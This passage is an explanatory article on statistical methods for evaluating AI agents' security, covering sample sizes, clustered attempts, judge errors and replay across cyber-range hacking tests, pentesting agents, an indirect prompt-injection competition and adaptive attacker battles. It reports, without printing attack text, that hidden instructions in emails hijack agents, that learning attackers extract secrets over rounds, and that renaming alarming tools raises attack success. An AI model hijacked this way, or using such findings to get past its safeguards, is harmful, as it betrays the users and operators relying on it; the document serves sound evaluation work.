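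Ten attempts per arm are too few even for a difference this large. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, 80% power takes roughly

attempts per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives 39 attempts per arm. A standard refinement, which uses the average of the two rates to set the significance threshold, raises the number to 42. Fisher's exact test is stricter and requires nearly 50. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so two arms of 42 attempts could use up to 8.4 billion tokens.

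Those attempts would settle the question only for this one network. AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one never completed. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for that difference is 0.21. The two ranges together are better evidence of improvement than either alone, but they are still only two networks. AISI's statement that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both ranges is much safer, because it requires only one completion of each.

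When a score comes from ten attempts, a single attempt changes it by ten percentage points. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that, in AISI's testing, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, a range with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 and doesn't explain the change. AISI was still plotting models' progress on this range in July 2026.

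### Credit for the steps completed

If the score records only completions, an attempt that fails at step 30 counts the same as one that fails at step 2. AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. This average distinguishes between models that never finish, and it usually provides more information per attempt.

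However, ten attempts provide only ten observations, not 320. An agent can't reach the later steps without completing the earlier ones, so a single obstacle can prevent it from completing any of the steps that follow.

Mythos Preview's average also depends heavily on its three completed attempts, which at 32 steps each account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only two more than the average for Opus 4.6. This spread implies a standard deviation of at least 6.9 steps and a standard error of at least 2.2 for the average. The six-step lead is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, before counting any uncertainty in the score of Opus 4.6.

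AISI plots the average against the number of tokens used, and some models have fewer attempts at the larger budgets. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. A jump in its curve at 10 million could come from the change in which attempts the average includes. AISI also shades the area between each model's best and worst attempts. This band tends to be wider with ten attempts than with five, even if the models are equally variable.

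Shorter tasks are easier to repeat, but AISI's suite of self-contained hacking tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so further replays of them would add no information. Even if the six were a random sample of long tasks, a model that solves only 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six.

### Penetration tests that find different flaws each time

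A penetration test looks for as many weaknesses in a system as possible, so its score gives more information than pass or fail. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for evaluating agents that do this work. Experts list the known vulnerabilities of each target, and a language model matches the agent's reports to the list. Each vulnerability counts once, however often the agent reports it. Recall is the share of the listed vulnerabilities that the agent finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

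The protocol scores repeated runs in two ways. It averages their scores to show what a single run typically achieves, and it merges their findings and scores them as one campaign. Merging resembles the union of solved tasks in the previous section, except that false reports accumulate too. If each run reports the same 20 real flaws and five new false ones, three merged runs contain 20 real flaws and 15 false reports, and precision falls from 80% for a single run to 57%.

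Conde and colleagues ran each setup three times on three targets with 108 listed vulnerabilities. Two open-source agents, PentAGI and Strix, gave very different results with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Merging three runs nearly doubled Strix's recall with little loss of precision, while PentAGI's precision fell markedly. *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2*, a companion post from Ethiack, the company behind the protocol, reports that 75% of PentAGI's correct findings appeared in all three runs. PentAGI had the higher average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but Strix had the best merged score of any setup on a measure that gives precision more weight. Which agent is better therefore depends on whether the buyer will run it once or several times.

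For so few runs, Conde and colleagues recommend the p-value from Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different variances, and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the arms' averages divided by the typical standard deviation of a run. PentAGI's average F1 was 12 points higher than Strix's, with a p-value of 0.058 and a d of 2.2. Ethiack treats the large d as showing a relevant difference, even though the p-value is above the significance threshold.

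But d adds no independent evidence. When both arms have n runs, Welch's test statistic is d × √(n/2), so with three runs per arm it is always 1.22 times d. A result then needs a d of at least 2.27 to be significant, so a d of around 2 falls just short. Small samples also exaggerate d, by about a quarter with three runs per arm. The difference in points with its confidence interval would be more useful, and here a 95% interval would include zero.

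The answer key can also bias the comparison toward one agent. Nobody knows every flaw in a realistic target, so a correct report can count as false because the flaw is missing from the key. Conde and colleagues have experts periodically review unmatched reports, add the real flaws to the key, and rescore the runs. An evaluator comparing two agents should review both agents' unmatched reports, because the agent whose reports get more review will gain precision.

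### No success in 50 attempts

When a benchmark tests attacks on an agent, a good result is often zero successful attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, and it is close to 3/n. After 50 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%. If the true rate were 5%, there would be an 8% chance of seeing no successful attacks in 50 attempts.

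Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 attempts with no successes. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. Showing that a small rate has halved is even harder. By the formula for comparing two success rates, telling 1.0% from 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,700 independent attempts per arm, which would produce only about 47 and 24 successes.

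Kaur also measures how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. With 520 test prompts, a clean result makes a 0.5% rate about 14 times more credible relative to 1%, but it makes 0.05% only 1.3 times more credible relative to 0.1%. Kaur adds that at a 1% rate, a clean result carries more evidence than a single observed failure. A single failure also favors 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts.

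One reproducible failure is enough to show that an agent can fail, while a clean result shows only that these attempts didn't find a failure. Better attacks can help more than extra prompts. Kaur gives an example, with invented rates, of a testing campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One clean result from that campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark where each prompt breaks unsafe systems 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05% of the time. A campaign that broke safe and unsafe systems equally often would not help tell them apart, however high its success rate.

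### Attempts that share an attack

All of these sample sizes assume independent attempts, but security benchmarks often build many tasks from a smaller number of attacks or scenarios. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a set of 1,148 simulated networks built from 287 attack chains, or four per chain. If networks from the same chain always produced the same result, the 1,148 networks would provide only as much information as 287 independent ones.

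The general correction multiplies the required number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of attempts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose a benchmark tries every attack 20 times and the correlation is 0.1. The multiplier is 2.9, and the 4,700 attempts needed to tell 1.0% from 0.5% become about 13,600. Using the same attacks in both arms and analysing the differences recovers part of the loss.

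### A competition with 271,588 attempts

Public competitions can collect far more attempts than any single team could. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models by hiding instructions in material that the agents read, such as an email. Participants made 271,588 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

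Participants chose which models to attack and how long to keep trying, and a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so the attempts were neither independent nor evenly divided. If they had been, each model would have faced about 20,900 attempts, and a 1% success rate would have had a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 1.0% from 1.5% easily.

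Suppose two models are equally vulnerable: on both, experts succeed in 10% of attempts and everyone else in 1%. If experts make 10% of the attempts on one model and 30% on the other, the measured success rates are 1.9% and 3.7%. Collecting more attempts in the same proportions would make this false difference more statistically significant.

The attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and submit it only if it seemed to have worked. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. An attacker who makes ten drafts for every submission lowers a model's success rate per attempt without the model being any safer.

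As precautions, the organisers hid the models' names, made the default choice of model effectively random, and removed duplicate attacks. Most models faced 130 to 160 different people, and the success rate showed no clear relation to that number. The test conditions still differed, because three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, used extended reasoning and the other ten didn't.

The 17-fold gap between the two ends of the ranking is too large for uneven effort alone to explain. Tests after the competition, in which the researchers tried the same attacks on other models, also suggest a real difference in robustness. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. No such evidence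 supports the half-point differences between neighbouring models. Attackers beat all 13 models at least once, so the competition found no difference in whether the models could be beaten at all.

### Which attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately.

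One published comparison they examine fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each goal and the older one had only one. In effect, the 89% is a pass@392 score and the 31% is a pass@1 score. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a baseline with no special method, allowing it 50 attempts per goal on an older Llama model. It scored 83%, compared with 88% for the best specialised method in another study, which used about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide, but it shows how much of a high score can come from repeated attempts.

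The second condition fails when the grader makes different errors on different arms. Let h be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each of two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other.

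False alarms distort measured success rates most when successes are rare. Suppose attacks on two agents both truly succeed 0.5% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of the successes. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the failures on one agent and 1% on the other, the measured rates are 0.9% and 1.4%. Most of the counted successes are then false alarms, which also account for the entire difference between the agents. When few attempts are flagged, a person can check them all. At a measured rate of 1.4%, 5,000 attempts leave only about 70 to review, although this won't find any successes that the judge missed.

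### Attackers who learn

A fixed list of attacks leaves out a real attacker's ability to adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. In each battle, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how the defender had responded to its earlier attempts. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in a total of 945 battles.

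Attackers won in the first round 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defender. Within 15 rounds, their success rates rose to between 7.9% and 16.8%. Having more chances could account for part of such a rise, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios, with a limit of 15 attempts for all attackers. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that information won none of 36.

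The rounds of a battle are therefore not replays, and a single-attempt success rate can't predict what a learning attacker will achieve. To compare two defenders, an evaluator has to give both the same attacker, number of rounds and feedback. The two arms can also share scenarios, but the individual attacks will still differ because the attacker reacts to each defender.

As defenders, Opus lost 25 of 315 battles and GPT-5.4 lost 30 of 315. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.57, and detecting a true difference of that size would take about 5,000 battles per defender. The totals were similar, but the models' results differed greatly in some scenarios. In one scenario about keeping a secret, Opus lost 9 of 15 battles and GPT-5.4 lost one. Jain and colleagues picked out that gap after seeing the results, then tested it with new battles, in which Opus lost 30 of 60 and GPT-5.4 lost 6 of 60. A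 different mix of scenarios could easily have changed which model had the better total.

### Scoring by replay

Evaluators can give every defender the same attacks by saving them and running them again. The 2026 AI Agent Security competition uses a similar method to score entries, re-executing each submission from a clean state under several models and settings. In the competition, "replay budget" means the time allowed to the scorer, whereas in a planned comparison it means the number of replays each arm receives.

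Replay keeps the submitted material, starting state and scoring rule fixed, and runs every submission against the same models. It also reveals successes that depended on leftover files or earlier changes to the environment. The models' token choices can still vary. The speed of the machines or hosted service can vary too, which matters if the scorer has a time limit.

Jain and colleagues measured how often successful attacks work again when replayed. They took the saved inputs from 62 battles that the attacker had won and ran them three times against each of the three defenders. Against the original defender, 125 of 186 replays (67%) succeeded, with a 95% interval of 58% to 76%, clustered by original battle. Some failures are to be expected because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked once, possibly by luck. The replays also used a conservative definition of success, which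 may explain some of the other failures.

A submission's score can therefore change considerably between replays. If a submission contains 50 attacks and each has a 67% chance of working, its score on one replay has a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

Replaying saved attacks also favors models that the attacks weren't developed against. Against the other two models, only 44 of 372 replays (12%) succeeded. A new model tested on attacks developed against older ones may look much safer than it would be against an attacker who could adapt to it.

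### Renamed tools and failed attempts

Replaying an attack can give a different score if the benchmark presents it differently. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, with 28,904 attempts on three benchmarks. They changed the wording that the agent sees, such as tool names, but not the harmful action or the scoring rule. On Agent Security Bench, replacing alarming names with neutral ones raised the attack success rate by 11.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. These effects are much larger than the gains developers usually look for, so both arms of a comparison need exactly the same wording.

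Each arm in that experiment had 540 attempts per model, from 36 tools with five tasks each and three repeats per task. All 15 attempts involving a tool share its new name, so Karamchandani and colleagues treated each tool as one cluster. They also paired results for the same tool across the arms. The 95% interval for GPT-5-mini runs from 4.4 to 19.1 points. If the 540 attempts per arm were treated as independent and unpaired, it would run from about 5.8 to 17.5. In general, the clusters should match the level at which the experimenter makes the change. If a new defence rewrote each task separately, the tasks could be the clusters.

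On a second benchmark, two of the arms turned out to be identical in every case, so the researchers treated them as replays and used the difference between their results as a direct measure of run-to-run noise.

Whether a small effect appears can depend on how success is defined. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful once the agent uses the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. When the researchers rewrote only the tools' descriptions, the attack success rate against Haiku 4.5 rose by 3.3 points under this definition but fell by 1.2 points under a stricter one that excluded refusals. Only the rise was statistically significant.

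With Haiku 4.5, 4.1% of attempts with the original names and 5.9% with the neutral ones failed before the agent produced a usable plan. Karamchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of the neutral names under three rules.

| Treatment of failed attempts in both arms | Increase in attack success, points | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 13.2 | 6.3 to 21.1 |
| Count them as unsuccessful attacks | 12.0 | 5.7 to 19.1 |
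| Count them as successful attacks | 13.9 | 6.9 to 21.9 |

The conclusion holds under all three rules, but each rule treats failed attempts the same way in both arms. In the worst case, the failed attempts would all have been successful attacks in one arm and unsuccessful attacks in the other. The estimated increase of 13 points could then be anywhere from 8 to 18 points, which is still above zero. For a difference of one to five points, the same uncertainty would include zero.

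The same problem affects a single score from the competition that Jain and colleagues organised. They left out 838 of 18,422 battles because the defender's software had failed, and attackers won 19.6% of the rest. Counting the failures as successful defences would lower the rate to 18.7%, and counting them as successful attacks would raise it to 23.2%. An evaluator who wants to detect a gain of a few points therefore has to keep the share of such failures well below that gain, or repeat the failed attempts under a rule fixed in advance.
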